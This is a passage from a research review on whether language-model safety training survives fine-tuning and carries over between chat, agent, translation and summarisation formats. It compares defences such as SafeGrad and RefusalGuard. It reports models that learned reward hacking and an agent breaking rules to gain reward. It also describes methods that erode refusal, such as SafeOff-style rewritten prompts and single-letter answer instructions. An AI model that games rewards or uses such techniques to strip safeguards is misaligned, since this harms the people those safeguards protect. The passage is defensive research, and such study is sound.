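Neither tool study trained a model. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a November 2025 experiment in which Anthropic did. The models had learned to cheat on tasks (reward hacking) during realistic reinforcement learning and had begun to misbehave in other ways. Anthropic then gave them safety training on chat-like prompts. The misbehaviour disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model worked as an agent, carrying out a task step by step.

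This before-and-after comparison shows partial transfer. If 70% of the misbehaviour remained in the worst case, chat training still removed about 30% of it. The safety training was more difficult than usual because it had to undo habits the models had learned while doing tasks. The researchers also measured misconduct in general, which includes more than complying with harmful requests.

Dubiński and colleagues found a similar dependence on context. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on code with hidden security flaws, which is known to make models give harmful or extreme answers on unrelated subjects. When they mixed in ordinary helpful conversations, the models rarely gave such answers to standard test questions. Even with 90% flawed code in the mixture, the rate was at most 0.4% for GPT-4o and at most 2.1% for GPT-4.1. When the same questions were formatted to resemble the coding data,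 the rates for that mixture were 25.0% and 43.3%.

This result is similar to that of the translation-tuned Llama model in *Multitask-Bench*, which kept translating harmful passages even though its training data included text-only refusals. In both cases, good examples in one format did not remove bad behaviour in another format where the training data had reinforced it.

The order of training seems to matter a lot. When the researchers trained GPT-4o on flawed code and then on 10,000 good conversations, bad answers in the code-like format fell to 0.41%, nearly all of them on two of the eight test questions. The original model gave none. In this experiment, chat training carried over almost completely to the other format. It is unclear why so much more misbehaviour survived in Anthropic's experiment, since the two differ in the models, the training method and the kind of misbehaviour.

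### Safety training on actions

Another approach is to train on the actions themselves. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on simulated office work with tools. The instructions included the rules, and the model could always finish the job without breaking them, but breaking a rule could earn more reward than any strategy that followed them all. One copy of the model was trained on the task reward alone, while another also lost a point for any run that contained a violation.

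The penalty's effect carried over very well to new wordings and new limits. Shen tested the models on fresh tasks with several request allowances, each phrased in two ways, and counted violations that gained more than honest work. The untrained model committed 10 in 288 runs, the task-only model 135 and the penalized model 1. The penalized model also had not become overly cautious, which is the counterpart of over-refusal in this test. When the allowance rose, it used the extra requests without exceeding the limit in 94 of 96 runs, compared with 52 for the untrained model.

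Transfer to new kinds of rule was less even. The table shows the share of runs with any violation:

| Trained on | Tested on | Untrained | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource limits | Separate limits for each account | 34% | 81% | 16% |
| Resource limits | Evidence rules that change during the task | 33% | 47% | 11% |
| Resource limits | Changing evidence rules and changing permissions | 58% | 55% | 44% |
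| Evidence rules | Spending limits, first set of tasks | 60% | 75% | 56% |
| Evidence rules | Spending limits, second set of tasks | 63% | 74% | 63% |

The "evidence rules" require the model to publish a test report that applies to the current version of its work. A model trained to respect resource limits got much better at following these rules, although the two kinds of rule seem to have little in common. The improvement also held when Shen rewrote the task for four other settings, including a warehouse and a public service. In the public-service version, however, the penalized model still broke a rule in more than half of its runs.

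In the opposite direction, the penalized model trained on evidence rules broke spending limits about as often as the untrained model. It broke them less often than the task-only model, but only because that model had become worse. The penalty prevented damage that ordinary task training would have caused, so in a sense this is protection that crosses from one mechanism to another, as Shen presents it, but learning to respect evidence rules hadn't taught the model to respect spending limits.

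The asymmetry may have arisen because the resource training covered two kinds of task and the evidence training covered only one. The effect of the direction of transfer therefore can't be separated from the effect of broader training data. Each comparison also used only one trained model per condition.

Shen's results are compatible with Anthropic's. Shen's training and these tests all used the same format, with the model calling tools under written rules, while Anthropic's safety training had to carry over from chat to agentic work. Refusal may carry over more easily to a new rule in the same format than to a new format. Testing the penalized models on harmful questions in an ordinary chat would show whether the restraint they learned in tool calls also affects what they write.

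## Experiments in which training on harmless tasks weakens refusal

A model that refuses harmful requests can lose some of that behaviour when fine-tuned on an unrelated task. In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned safety-trained chat models on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used harmless instruction datasets, and the models became more likely to answer harmful requests. In 2024, He, Xia and Henderson traced much of this effect to a small part of such data. They picked 100 harmless examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful answers and differed from those of refusals. After training on these examples, the model complied with more than 70% of harmful requests, compared with 13% after training on 100 random examples, according to *Follow the Gradient* (2026).

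### How much damage ordinary data does

Later experiments found effects of widely different sizes. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, built their own refusing model so that they would know what safety data it was trained on. They trained the pre-trained Llama 2 7B on 52,000 ordinary conversations and on safe answers to 7,774 harmful questions. This model gave harmful answers to 3.3% of test requests. Further training on SAMSum, a set of about 16,000 chat conversations with summaries, raised this to 29.7%.

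In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a newer Llama model on 1,000 SAMSum examples and found almost no damage to refusal. They also found almost none after training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but in *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026) found that training on GSM8K did a great deal of damage.

| Study | Model | Harmless training data | Harmful compliance afterwards |
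|---|---|---|---|
| Hsiung and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | SAMSum | 29.7% |
| Hsiung and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Alpaca, 52,000 examples | 32.3% |
| Hsiung and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 100 Alpaca questions that ask for lists | 69.7% |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | SAMSum, 1,000 examples | 2% |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | GSM8K, 1,000 examples | 3% |
| Asif and Mohammadi Amiri | Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 36% |
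| Asif and Mohammadi Amiri | Gemma 2 2B | GSM8K | 42% |

Hsiung and colleagues used a different set of harmful requests and a classifier that flags unsafe answers, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the rest. But the GSM8K results for the two Llama models were both measured on AdvBench, a common set of harmful requests, and both teams used LoRA adapters. The gap between 3% and 36% could come from the models, the learning rate or the length of training, and nobody has run the comparison that would show which. Jan and colleagues' results also varied widely with the harmless task, so no single figure describes the effect of harmless fine-tuning in general.

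Fine-tuning on 100 list questions from Alpaca weakened refusal more than fine-tuning on the whole dataset. Hsiung and colleagues found these questions by sorting Alpaca into 20 groups of examples with similar internal representations, without looking for resemblance to harmful data. They think a model overfits when its training examples are very alike. Format may also matter, because a harmful request for instructions often calls for a list too, but the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

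### Harmless requests that the model tends to refuse

Wang and colleagues propose a more specific mechanism, which they call safety offset learning. Training a model to answer a harmful request replaces a refusal with an answer. So does training it to answer a harmless request that it would otherwise have refused, perhaps because of the wording. If the model learns from these harmless examples to refuse less in general, it will also refuse fewer harmful requests.

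They first tested the idea by inserting alarming keywords into harmless instructions and keeping the original harmless answers. They put one, two or four keywords at the start or end of each instruction, or scattered them through it. The first percentage in each cell is the share of these instructions that Llama 3.1 8B refused before training. The second is the model's harmful compliance rate on AdvBench after training.

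| Position of the keywords | One keyword | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100%, then 13% | 81%, then 9% | 100%, then 17% |
| End | 72%, then 9% | 64%, then 6% | 94%, then 5% |
| Scattered | 33%, then 11% | 43%, then 32% | 91%, then 69% |

Four keywords caused almost equal refusal before training whether they were at the end of the prompt or scattered through it, but harmful compliance after training was 5% with the keywords at the end and 69% with them scattered. Wang and colleagues conclude that training weakens refusal only if the model refuses the training prompts often enough and has no shortcut for telling them apart from real harmful requests. When the keywords always come last, the model can learn to ignore the end of the prompt and leave the rest of its refusal behaviour unchanged. Each result comes from one training run, so small differences mean little, but this difference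 is very large.

The formula from the theory section gives a plausible explanation for this. In that formula, a training step's effect on another prompt depends on a training signal and on how much the two prompts share. A prompt that the model expects to refuse produces a strong signal against refusing, but a shortcut reduces what the prompt shares with harmful requests, so the signal has little effect on them. Wang and colleagues didn't measure the signal or how much the prompts share.

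#### Rewriting whole instructions

Their main dataset, SafeOff, avoids keywords. For each of 1,000 Alpaca examples, a search program keeps the original answer but rewrites the instruction word by word, favouring natural wording that makes the model more likely to reply "I can't fulfill that request." In one example, the prompt asks for a review of a "science-driven space disaster movie" and the answer is a friendly review of *The Martian*. Llama Guard flagged none of the examples.

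The search lowers the refusal loss on that sentence, averaged over its word pieces. A low loss means the model has a strong tendency to refuse. To test whether this tendency causes the damage, Wang and colleagues took 100 source examples and made four rewrites of each, at four levels of refusal loss. They trained Llama 3.1 8B separately on each level, with the same answers and number of steps. A judge model then scored each trained model's answers to harmful requests from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help).

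| Mean refusal loss | Typical probability per word piece | Prompts refused before training | Harm score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.19 | 30% | 6% | 1.07 |
| 0.89 | 41% | 18% | 1.62 |
| 0.58 | 56% | 49% | 1.72 |
| 0.26 | 77% | 88% | 2.03 |

Training on the unmodified instructions gave a score of 1.00, close to the original model's 1.01. The harm therefore rose steadily with how likely the model initially was to refuse, even though the training answers were identical. This is the best-controlled evidence in the study, although there was again only one training run per level.

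After training on all 1,000 rewrites, the Llama 3.1 model scored an average of 2.82, compared with 1.13 after training on ordinary Alpaca data and 4.64 after training on openly harmful data. Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B behaved similarly. In the Llama 3.1 model, 94% of answers to AdvBench contained none of the listed refusal phrases, but the average score of 2.82 means that many of those answers gave limited help. The model refused 3.5% of ordinary instructions, compared with 3.0% before, so the training had not changed its general willingness to answer.

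#### Does this explain ordinary damage?

The original Llama 3.1 model refused only 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions. A small share of SafeOff examples in the training data had little effect on harmful compliance. With 1,000 training examples, filled out with ordinary Alpaca data, harmful compliance was 4% without SafeOff examples, 15% when they made up half of the set, 30% when they made up seven-tenths, and 94% when they made up all of it.

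Mixing in summaries weakened the effect less. With 1,000 SafeOff examples and 2,000 SAMSum summaries, 96% of answers to harmful requests contained no refusal phrase, although the harm score fell from 2.47 to 1.90. The two tests differ in the number of SafeOff examples and in the type of ordinary data, so they don't prove that summaries protect refusal of open requests less well than open instructions do.

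The mechanism could matter most to people who fine-tune a model to reduce over-refusal. Some models refused to summarize court rulings or list the themes of interviews with shooting victims, as earlier sections described. If a court collected the documents its model had refused to summarize, wrote proper summaries and trained the model on them, it would be building something close to SafeOff. Wang and colleagues tested only open requests, so it's unknown whether such training would weaken refusal of harmful summaries, harmful questions or both.

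Wang and colleagues also tried to confirm that the direction of the change matters. They trained the model on the same rewritten prompts paired with refusals, which should have left safety intact. The model refused every harmful request, but it also refused 100% of harmless ones when every training refusal was the same sentence, and 66.5% when the refusals varied. They report this control as unresolved, since a model that refuses so many harmless requests can't be used to test the theory.

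A comparison of parameter changes offers only slight support. Across the examined matrices, SafeOff and ordinary Alpaca training produced fairly similar changes (cosine 0.62). In the 5% of entries where these changes differed most, SafeOff was closer than Alpaca to one set of harmful training (0.13 against 0.04) and barely closer to another (0.23 against 0.20). The cosine between SafeOff and Alpaca fell to −0.06 in those entries, but selecting the entries where two sets of changes differ most will usually make them look unrelated.

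### Similarity between safety data and later training

Hsiung and colleagues asked whether the original safety data affects how well refusal survives. For each harmful question and its safe answer, they measured how similar the model's internal representation was to those of the later task's examples. They then built models with the most similar safety examples, the least similar or a random selection, and trained each on the later task. The table shows the share of harmful answers afterwards:

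| Model | Later training | Safety examples | Most similar | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Alpaca | 5,000 | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | Alpaca | 1,000 | 48.3% | 56.3% | 45.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | SAMSum | 5,000 | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | SAMSum | 1,000 | 55.0% | 48.7% | 47.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | Alpaca | 5,000 | 52.8% | 53.3% | 48.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | Alpaca | 1,000 | 56.0% | 59.3% | 50.3% |
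| Llama 2 13B | SAMSum | 5,000 | 80.3% | 76.3% | 70.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | SAMSum | 1,000 | 85.7% | 80.0% | 77.0% |

The least similar safety data gave the safest model in all eight comparisons, which is hard to attribute to chance. But the effect is modest, and random data gave the least safe model in three of the four Alpaca comparisons, when it should have come in the middle. The largest gap, 10.3 points for the 13B model after SAMSum, overstates the difference in durability because the models already differed before the later training. With 5,000 safety examples, the 13B models built on the most similar data gave harmful answers to 16.7% of requests at that stage, compared with 10.3% for those built on the least similar.

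The amount of safety data mattered more than how it was selected. With all 7,774 safety examples, the 13B model gave harmful answers to 53.3% of requests after fine-tuning on SAMSum, 17 percentage points lower than with the best selection of 5,000.

This seems to conflict with the results of Eiras and colleagues, who protected refusal by rewriting safety examples to match the format of the new task. The difference is most likely due to timing. Eiras and colleagues mixed their examples into the new training, so the model saw refusals and answers in the same format together and had to distinguish them. Hsiung and colleagues trained on the safety data first and included nothing in the later training to preserve refusal. Their safety data also consisted entirely of harmful questions, so similarity in their experiments doesn't mean a shared task format.

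If the result extended to task formats, refusals taught on summarization requests would be the most vulnerable to later training on harmless summaries. A developer might then need to keep some examples of refusing such requests in that later training. Hsiung and colleagues didn't test this.

### Safety training that lasted in agents

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) found that most of the safety gained from safety training survived further training, although Plaut had expected it to erode. The experiment used ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks with simulated tools, in which most requests are legitimate but easy to carry out dangerously. In one task, the user asks for "a larger dosage" of a patient's diabetes drug without naming the dose. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and entered it in the record before safety training, but asked for the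 dose afterwards.

Plaut trained four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters first on safety and then on helpfulness, using direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to prefer the better of two responses. Judge models scored each trait separately from 0 to 3. The share of the safety gain that survived is

(safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness training alone) / (safety after safety training alone − safety after helpfulness training alone)

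A value of 1 means the second stage did not reduce the model's safety, and 0 means the model ended up no safer than if it had never had the safety training. The average was 0.84, and individual models ranged from 0.64 to 1.05. When Plaut reversed the order of the stages, almost none of the helpfulness gain remained after the safety training.

This is compatible with the damage found in chat models, because almost none of these tasks call for a refusal, and both stages of training used the same kind of task and the same tools. The helpfulness training may also have put little pressure on safety, since helpfulness and safety scores were almost unrelated in the data Plaut used to build the preference pairs (R² = 0.01). That would fit the idea that harmless training does most damage when it works against the model's cautious responses. Among the trained models, however, the more helpful ones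 tended to be less safe (R² = 0.77), and Plaut could not rule out that the helpfulness training was ineffective.

### SafeGrad

SafeGrad, which Yi and colleagues designed for companies that fine-tune models on customers' data, uses the one-sided projection from the theory section. At each step it computes g_user, the gradient on a batch of the customer's data, and g_align, the gradient on a batch of safety data. If the two conflict, it removes the part of g_user that opposes g_align. It then updates the model by stepping against g_user + ρ·g_align, where ρ weights the safety term and is 1 by default.

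The safety term doesn't train the model on a fixed refusal. For each harmful prompt in the safety data, it compares the current model's probabilities for every possible next word with those of the original model θ₀, and penalizes the difference:

L_align(θ) = average of KL(P_θ₀ ‖ P_θ)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate. The safety gradient is therefore zero at the start, when the two models are the same, and takes effect only after the model has drifted. Matching distributions also gives the model much more information per example than a single refusal sentence does.

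#### Results with harmful data mixed in

The experiments address a harder problem than harmless fine-tuning, because Yi and colleagues deliberately put harmful questions and answers into the customer's data. In the main test, Gemma 3 4B learned to label the sentiment of film reviews from 1,000 examples, of which 5% to 25% were harmful. Defences that needed safety data had 100 examples. The table shows the share of answers to 1,000 harmful prompts that Llama Guard flagged, and the average accuracy on sentiment:

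| Defence | 5% harmful | 15% harmful | 25% harmful | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.9% | 53.0% | 53.8% | 94.3% |
| Mix safety examples into the data | 3.1% | 24.2% | 37.5% | 94.2% |
| Alternate between customer and safety data (Lisa) | 13.1% | 36.5% | 44.5% | 94.1% |
| Link a secret trigger to safe answers (BESA) | 5.0% | 17.0% | 22.5% | 93.6% |
| Train without a safety prompt, then add one in use (PTST) | 3.7% | 13.6% | 19.7% | 93.4% |
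| SafeGrad | 3.3% | 4.3% | 4.2% | 93.7% |

SafeGrad is clearly the best defence when much of the fine-tuning data is harmful. It did similarly well on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B (2.9% and 5.8% on average), and when the customer's task was sorting news by topic or solving GSM8K problems. When only 5% of the data was harmful, plain mixing worked just as well.

With entirely harmless data, the cosine between the two gradients was 0.02, so on average the projection had nothing to remove, and any protection would have to come from the safety term. The low cosine also makes gradient conflict an unlikely explanation for damage from harmless data, at least in this setup. The curved training paths that Springer and colleagues describe can arise without any initial conflict. *When Safety Routing Breaks* instead attributes the loss to disruption of a mechanism near the model's output that turns harmful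 requests into refusals.

#### Which part does the work?

The choice of safety loss made a large difference. With 10 safety examples, SafeGrad's harmful rate was 4.6% with the KL loss and 31.5% with ordinary training on refusals. With 20% harmful data and 100 safety examples, the rate was 32.7% for plain mixing, 11.7% for SafeGrad with ordinary refusal training, and 4.4% for SafeGrad with the KL loss.

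The drop from 32.7% to 11.7% doesn't isolate the effect of the projection, because the weighting of the safety data changed too. Plain mixing gave the model one safety example for every ten of the customer's. SafeGrad used a batch of safety data at every step and, with ρ at 1, gave the safety gradient the same weight as the customer's. The missing comparison would keep the safety batch, the weight and the KL loss but leave out the projection. That version could do nearly as well, since Xin and colleagues found that well-chosen fixed weights match gradient surgery.

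The projection's direct effect on the customer's gradient was also small. At 25% harmful data, the cosine between the customer's gradient and the safety gradient was −0.05, so the projection removed a component only 5% as long as the customer's gradient. Removing it could still matter if the safety gradient was much shorter than the customer's, as it would be early in training with the KL loss.

### RefusalGuard

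Asif and Mohammadi Amiri protect the model's internal activity instead of its gradients. They freeze the original model and train small modules that edit its hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer. Before training, they find a few directions in the hidden states that go with refusal in the original model. If h is a hidden state, h̃ is the edited version and P is the projection onto the refusal directions, training minimizes

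task loss + λ · average of ‖P(h̃ − h)‖²

Suppose a hidden state has three numbers and refusal depends only on the first. The penalty for an edit of (−0.5, 2, 1) is then (−0.5)²λ = 0.25λ, and the module can change the other two numbers without increasing it.

The table shows results after training on GSM8K, with LoRA as the comparison. The severe column gives the share of AdvBench answers that received the highest or nearly the highest harmfulness rating.

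| Model and method | AdvBench | DirectHarm4 | JailbreakBench | Severe | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, LoRA | 42.0% | 39.0% | 46.0% | 48% | 78.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B, RefusalGuard | 5.0% | 7.0% | 6.0% | 28% | 74.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | 36.0% | 34.0% | 39.0% | 42% | 81.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RefusalGuard | 3.5% | 5.0% | 4.2% | 24% | 79.3% |

On AdvBench, compliance with harmful requests fell by about 90%, while accuracy dropped by two to four points. Results for Llama were similar after training on medical questions and on general instructions.

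The severity ratings are much less encouraging and don't fit the other figures. On AdvBench, RefusalGuard's Llama model refused 96.5% of requests, yet 24% of its answers were rated severely harmful. At least a fifth of the answers must therefore have been counted as refusals and also rated severely harmful. Either some answers counted as refusals go on to help, or some genuine refusals are rated as harmful. A severity rating for the original model would help to decide which, but the results don't include one. By severity rating, RefusalGuard cut severe answers from 42% to 24%, a far smaller gain than the other figures show. Exact-match scores on GSM8K are also higher than accuracy, which is odd because the paper defines exact match as the stricter measure.

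RefusalGuard includes the kind of ablation that SafeGrad lacks. In one set of tests on Llama 3.1 8B, the same editing method without the penalty led to 41% harmful compliance. With the penalty, the rate was 12% at λ = 0.1. At λ = 0.5 it was 7%, the same as before fine-tuning, so the penalty itself prevented much of the increase. The average task score fell from 0.781 without the penalty to 0.772 at λ = 0.1 and 0.749 at λ = 0.5.

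However, it does not guarantee that a module will preserve the refusal directions on harmful requests, because training applies it only to edits made on the new task's inputs, such as mathematics problems.

### Which formats these studies cover

None of these experiments tests whether a model still refuses to summarize or translate harmful text.

| Study or method | Safety data | Harmless task | Safety test |
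|---|---|---|---|
| Hsiung and colleagues | Harmful questions with safe answers | Open instructions, summaries | Open harmful requests |
| Wang and colleagues | None added | Open instructions, some with summaries or mathematics | Open harmful requests |
| Plaut | Tool use | Tool use | Tool use |
| SafeGrad | Open harmful requests | Sentiment, news topics, mathematics | Open harmful requests |
| RefusalGuard | None in training; refusal directions from the original model | Mathematics, medical questions, open instructions | Open harmful requests |

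SafeGrad's safety data and test prompts both come from an expanded version of BeaverTails. A model could keep refusing such questions while becoming more willing to translate harmful text, as some of Jan and colleagues' models did, and the test wouldn't detect the change. RefusalGuard could likewise fail to cover refusal on other tasks if its refusal directions reflect only open requests, because Joad and colleagues found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal.

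### Whether mixing in safety data does as well

The simplest defence is to add refusals to the new training data. Hsiung and colleagues added safety examples amounting to 3% of SAMSum, and the harmful rate of their fully safety-trained 7B model fell from 29.7% to 2.7%. The quality of its summaries didn't decline. With Alpaca, the same proportion reduced the rate only from 32.3% to 21.7%. With the 100 list questions, the rate was still 60.7% even when they added 10% safety examples.

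Fine-tuning on Alpaca may weaken refusal more than fine-tuning on SAMSum because the harmful test requests look much more like Alpaca's open instructions than like conversations to be summarized. Alpaca trains the model to complete thousands of open requests, which could make it less likely to refuse harmful ones. If so, the low rate after SAMSum is little evidence about requests for harmful summaries, where training on SAMSum would weaken refusal most.

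The secret-trigger defence from the SafeGrad comparison did much better on Alpaca. Hsiung and colleagues found that it cut the rate to 3.7% with safety examples making up only 1% of the data, though the model's answers scored slightly lower for quality than with plain mixing (5.3 against 5.7 out of 10). After SAMSum, the two methods had about the same rate, at 2.0% and 2.7%. However, when the original model had seen only 1,000 safety examples, the rate after SAMSum was at most 7.3% with plain mixing and at least 15.7% with the secret trigger.

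Other work also raises doubts about simply mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that this approach usually requires a large amount of safety data. *DataRx* (2026) reports that adding randomly chosen safety examples gave highly inconsistent results, which suggests that the choice of examples matters as well as the number.

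The published comparisons are not fair because the methods use different amounts of computation. SafeGrad used 3.8 times as much computation (memory multiplied by time) as ordinary fine-tuning, or twice as much when it used the simpler refusal loss. With that much computation, a developer could mix many more than 100 safety examples into the training data. The tests of RefusalGuard on harmless data compare it only with LoRA, and not with mixing in safety examples.

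*ASCENT* (2026), which introduces another gradient-based defence, comes closest to a fair test. It compares the full method with two simpler controls that use the same harmful examples and safety judge, and calculate the safety gradient the same number of times. Both controls made the model substantially safer than ordinary fine-tuning did, so repeated training on safety accounts for much of the benefit. But the controls still depend on a specialized safety gradient, so they don't show how well plain mixing would have worked.

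Some researchers try to avoid the extra computation of gradient surgery by selecting the training data beforehand. *Training Data Selection with Gradient Orthogonality for Efficient Domain Adaptation* (2026) puts the computation for surgery at two to three times that of ordinary training, and instead selects examples whose gradients are already perpendicular to those of the behaviour it protects. *GradShield* (2026) rates each training example by whether learning it would lower the model's safety score. To save computation, it calculates this rating on the original model with a single safety example. If that example is a harmful question, the filter could let through data that weakens the model's refusal to translate harmful text.

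When fine-tuning on a customer's harmless data, mixing in refusals is a sensible first choice because it is simple and needs few resources, but the secret trigger is also worth trying because it worked much better after fine-tuning on Alpaca. None of these studies compares SafeGrad or RefusalGuard with plain mixing on entirely harmless data. The case for SafeGrad is much stronger when the data may contain a lot of harmful material. Any safety examples should include refusals in the new task's format, because Jan and colleagues found that refusals of ordinary text requests gave the least protection in that format.

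## Evidence on why refusal fails to carry over

The literature suggests four explanations for why refusal taught on questions may never carry over to translation or summarization, and more than one may be true of the same model. Harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusal that a model already has, but that doesn't explain why refusal would fail to carry over in the first place.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
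|---|---|
| Missing format: the safety data contain no refusals in that format | Adding refusals in the format repairs the gap |
| Habit: instruction tuning taught the model to complete standard tasks | Refusal is weakest on the tasks most common in instruction tuning |
| Unused recognition: the model can recognise the harm but doesn't check for it | Asking for a check raises refusal of harmful text and leaves harmless text alone |
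| Instruction over text: refusal responds to the instruction more than to the enclosed text | Changing the instruction affects refusal more than changing the text does |

### Missing format

Chu and colleagues looked for this gap in HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which people chose the better of two model answers. They describe it as the largest public dataset of its kind. They read 500 examples and found none that resembled a translation task containing harmful text.

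The dataset may contain refusals even though the sample of 500 had none. If the sample was random, refusals could make up as much as 0.6% of the dataset (with 95% confidence), and a share that small can matter. In *Cross-Task Defense*, refusals that made up only 0.5% of the training data greatly reduced Llama 2's harmful compliance.

Outsiders also don't know how closely HH-RLHF resembles the data used to train Llama, Gemini or GPT models. OpenAI may have left refused translations out of its training data on purpose, because its published rules let a model translate most text a user supplies.

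In training experiments, adding refusals in a format makes a model refuse far more often in that format. This supports the missing-format explanation, but the habit explanation predicts the same result, since examples of refusing to translate would also break a habit of translating everything.

Gaps in the safety data can't by themselves explain why refusal carries over to some missing formats more than others. If Llama 2's safety data consisted of questions and chat, it included neither summarization nor translation, yet the 7B model summarized harmful documents far more often than it translated them.

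### Habit

Fu and colleagues propose that refusal fails to carry over because of an imbalance between two stages of training. Instruction tuning teaches the model to complete standard text tasks, while refusal training concentrates on open questions. The model could therefore learn to prioritize usefulness on familiar text tasks and safety on questions. Fu and colleagues call this speculation and say they have no direct way to measure it.

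They offer two indirect tests. The first uses document length. Instruction tuning often includes long documents, while refusal training mostly uses short prompts, so they expected Llama 2 to refuse long documents less often. It did, except when the task was to restore capital letters or predict the next sentence. They suggest these two tasks are rare in instruction tuning.

The length result fits the missing-format explanation equally well, because long harmful documents are also missing from the safety data. The account of the two exceptions also conflicts with the study's main results. If restoring capitals is rare in instruction tuning, Llama 2 should have refused it more often than the common tasks. But the 13B model refused it less often than any other task except summarization. It refused translation most often, though Fu and colleagues list translation as a common task. Adding a request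 to translate also made the 7B model refuse more documents, when a habit of translating should have made it refuse fewer.

In the second test, Llama 2 was more likely to process a harmful document if it had already completed tasks on another document in the same chat, even a harmless one. Fu and colleagues attribute this to a kind of inertia. But the model's parameters don't change during a chat, so the result provides little evidence about habits that training creates.

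The best evidence for habit comes from controlled fine-tuning. Jan and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on translation, and it kept translating harmful passages even when its training data included text-only refusals. Training on one task can therefore create a habit that refusals in another format don't override, although their two commercial models didn't show the same effect. Habit also doesn't explain well which tasks Llama 2 refused.

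### Unused recognition

Chu and colleagues also tested whether models fail to use an ability they have. They asked six models to translate 94 hateful passages, using a plain request, a request with an instruction not to check whether the text was safe, and a request with an instruction to check first. Two people labelled the answers.

When asked to judge whether a passage was harmful before translating it, five of the models (Gemma, Vicuna, Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo) gave harmful answers for fewer than 5% of the passages. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate fell from 100% to 27.7%. All six models followed their own judgments more than 93.5% of the time, refusing passages they had labelled harmful and translating the others. Chu and colleagues call the models "unwitting accomplices" because they can tell harmful from harmless text but don't always use this ability.

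Telling a model not to check made little difference, except to GPT-4 Turbo, whose rate rose by 23.4 points, apparently because it had already been checking some of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate couldn't rise because it was already 100%.

The results look impressive, but there are several reasons for caution:

- Some models may have had little room to improve. In the main experiment, the Moderation API flagged an average of at most 0.02 answers per hateful passage, across all nine tasks, for Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3. The API probably misses some harmful translations, so their true starting rates could be higher.
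- The experiment included no harmless passages. A model that refused everything after a request to check would have achieved a perfect score.
- Hate was the category of harm that models handled best in the main experiment, so they might be worse at recognising other kinds, such as graphic violence.
- A request to check for safety hints that the user expects a refusal. It is also a change of instruction, so the result is what one would expect if refusal depended mainly on the instruction.

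The last problem is the most serious because it prevents the experiment from separating unused recognition from dependence on the instruction. Including harmless passages would help separate them, since a model that uses the check should still translate those passages, while one that merely reacts to the mention of safety should refuse some of them.

Most models refuse partly harmful documents less often than wholly harmful ones, which adds some indirect support. A model that checked every part should still find the harmful material, so these models seem to react to an overall impression of the text.

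### Instruction over text

Refusal training could teach a model to react to how a request is worded. *Refuse without Refusal* found that standard refusal sentences in the training data encourage models to rely on superficial cues instead of meaning. If every refused example is a question, the model could learn to treat the question form as one of these cues, and a request to translate an article lacks that form.

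Epifantsev and colleagues changed the instruction while keeping the dangerous content fixed. They took 154 hazardous questions that Llama 3.1 8B usually refused as open-ended questions but answered correctly as multiple-choice questions. Each prompt contained the question and four options. They measured the probability that the model's answer would begin with "I". On this material, 99.5% of the model's refusals began with that word, compared with 1.7% of its other answers.

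When the prompt contained only the question and options, the probability of refusal was about 0.5. Adding an instruction to reply with a single letter lowered it to about 0.05 and raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75. Stating that the question was multiple-choice had much less effect. The result was the same for three wordings of the instruction, and whether the instruction was in the user message or the system prompt.

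This shows that one instruction can greatly reduce refusal of the same content. But telling the model to reply with a letter makes every other first word less likely, including those that begin helpful explanations. The drop in refusals may therefore come from obeying a strict output format and have little to do with how the model treats harm. An instruction to summarize leaves the first word open, so the result may not extend to summaries.

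In Fu and colleagues' results for Llama 2 7B, the text affected the processing rate about as much as the instruction did, even though all the documents compared were harmful. They ranked the documents with a program that scores toxic language. The rate was 14 to 24 points higher for the thousand least toxic documents than for the thousand most toxic, depending on the task. The gap between the most-processed and least-processed tasks was 15 points on the most toxic set and 20 on the least toxic.

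Llama 2's refusals therefore depended heavily on the enclosed text, which rules out the strong form of the explanation for that model. The results fit well with a weaker form, in which the instruction strengthens or weakens the model's reaction to the text.

### Refusal inside the model

A model that translates a harmful passage may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected the harm and translated the passage anyway. Its behaviour alone can't show which happened, so researchers have looked at its activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer for each word or word fragment.

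Arditi, Obeso and colleagues introduced the standard method in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). It averages the activations at one layer and position over a set of harmful prompts, does the same for harmless prompts, and subtracts:

r = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

If the average activations were (3, 1) and (1, 1), the refusal direction would be their difference, (2, 0), and only the first number would matter. Real activations have thousands of numbers. Arditi and colleagues found that changing activations along the single refusal direction controlled whether the models refused. Researchers can also use the cosine to measure how closely a new prompt's activations align with that direction.

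Epifantsev and colleagues calculated this cosine at layer 11 of Llama 3.1 8B, where the direction was clearest:

| Prompt | Cosine with the refusal direction |
|---|---|
| Harmless comparison prompts | about 0.03 |
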